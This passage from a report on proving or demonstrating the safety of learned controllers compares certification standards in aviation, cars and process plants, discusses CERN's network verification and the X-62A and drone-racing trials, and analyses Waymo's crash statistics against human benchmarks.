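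It is also unclear how much a monitor would reduce the evidence regulators require for the network itself. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because the network is one part of a larger system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government research report from June 2026, considers runtime assurance as a way to reduce risk but still recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

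### Cars and process plants

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for the developer of an autonomous vehicle to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It does not prescribe a design method or set a maximum crash rate. A developer can therefore combine proofs, tests and road data without tracing every requirement to code, but the result depends heavily on how critically the assessors read the argument.

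In process plants such as refineries, IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, the separate equipment that shuts a process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Fink, Adiego and colleagues note in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that the standard does not consider neural networks for this role. A network could still run the process in normal operation with a conventional shutdown system as a backup, much like runtime assurance in aviation.

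CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has studied a network that regulates a cooling tower by imitating a conventional controller that plans ahead. In earlier work there, researchers verified several of the network's properties, including whether the fan could ever run within a certain range of speeds. They could check this by using a verifier to try to prove that no input produces a speed in that range. Any counterexample would be an input that does.

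Each property concerned a single pass through the network, so standard network verifiers could check it. The properties do not establish that the water stays below a given temperature, because that would also require a model of the tower. Fink and colleagues also found that writing the requirements was a major practical difficulty. A safety engineer may start with "the temperature must never exceed 60°C", a control engineer turns this into limits on the system, and a specialist in formal methods translates those limits into logic. The three use different vocabularies and often have to repeat the process several times.

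### Learned systems in the air

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has taken a neural network through part of the FAA's process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm (level D). It gave the FAA details of the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and that the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper. The FAA did not relax the usual level D requirements for the network.

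This shows that existing rules can accommodate a small advisory network. It is weak evidence about controllers, because the network only advises a pilot, who controls the aircraft.

Reinforcement-learned policies have flown aircraft directly, but only in experiments. In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported that safety pilots on board could switch the agents off but never had to during the dogfights. The programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if a single version had made all 21 flights without a safety pilot taking over, that would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that a pilot would need to take over on fewer than about 13% of flights.

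Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raced a small drone against three human champions. The policy learned in a simulator adjusted with data from real flights. Its reward was dense, since the drone earned reward for any progress towards the next gate. The drone won 15 of 25 races, but six of its ten defeats involved a collision with the other drone or a gate. That accident rate would be unacceptable in almost any use other than racing. The experiment came with no proof that the drone would stay safe.

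### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis provide far more operating data. Waymo's taxis combine learned components with conventional software. The company had data on 220 million driverless miles in five areas by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and a September update extended the total to 271 million (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*).

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by using human crash rates on surface streets to estimate how many crashes people would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts all of its own crashes, regardless of fault. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the September update showed 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82%. Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries up to March, a reduction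 of 94%.

These figures imply the approximate crash counts in the table. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes involving | Miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 271 million | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 220 million | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |

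The evidence on injuries is strong because the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole reduction. The estimate for serious injuries is less precise because it rests on only three crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a slightly larger reduction from the September update, which is well within the interval.

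In July 2026, an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes and a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction.

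The results varied a lot between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Austin was an exception to the favourable pattern, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Data quality matters more in San Francisco, because a human benchmark about 1.5 times too high would remove the difference there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the comparison because crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

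### What the record leaves out

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test of the death rate would need if no failures occurred. But that test assumes a single version of the software and uses the national death rate, which includes rural roads and motorways. Waymo's headline figures also don't give a separate death rate, because they combine deaths with serious injuries.

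Rarer faults are even harder to detect. If some combination of circumstances caused a fatal crash once in a billion miles on average, a fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without such a crash.

A record from one place is also limited evidence about another. Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March. At the average human rate for the five areas, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even zero such crashes would be weak evidence that the cars are safer. For this reason, Waymo leaves cities with too few miles out of its city-by-city charts. The uncertainty is even greater for conditions in which the cars have hardly driven, such as heavy snow.

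Waymo's safety record covers the whole service, including the sensors, maps, conventional software, maintenance and choice of streets, so we can't tell from it whether a particular learned component makes the cars safer. To find out, Waymo could run two fleets that differ only in that component. At the current rate of injury crashes, each fleet would need to drive about 500 million miles for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in that rate.

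### Records or proof

Waymo presents its record as evidence that its cars already make roads safer. In an earlier update, it estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, when its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. It added that some medical professionals regard such a record as a public health breakthrough. On that estimate, taking the fleet off the road for a year while engineers looked for a proof would lead to about 45 more serious-injury crashes.

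Newcomb and Ochoa argue that testing in general cannot capture the complex behaviour of machine learning well enough for safety-critical uses, and that formal methods should cover what it misses. Fink and colleagues note that the newer standards for machine learning, including ISO/PAS 8800, also recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

The case for relying on operating records is stronger for driverless cars, at least for common injuries in cities where the fleet has driven many miles. The alternative is human drivers, who have no proof of safety either and crash often enough to provide a measurable benchmark. Nobody can yet write a complete requirement for driving through a city, so any proof has to cover narrower properties, such as keeping enough distance to stop. Such proofs would still help guard against rare faults that the records cannot reveal.

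A learned flight controller would replace conventional software that already meets very demanding standards, and no trial could last long enough to show that the new controller was equally safe. The FAA's approach is to start with less critical functions and build up experience. Regulators and companies should learn from this which kinds of evidence work, but millions of uneventful hours from a network that suggests cruising altitudes would provide very little evidence about the failure rate of one that lands the aircraft.
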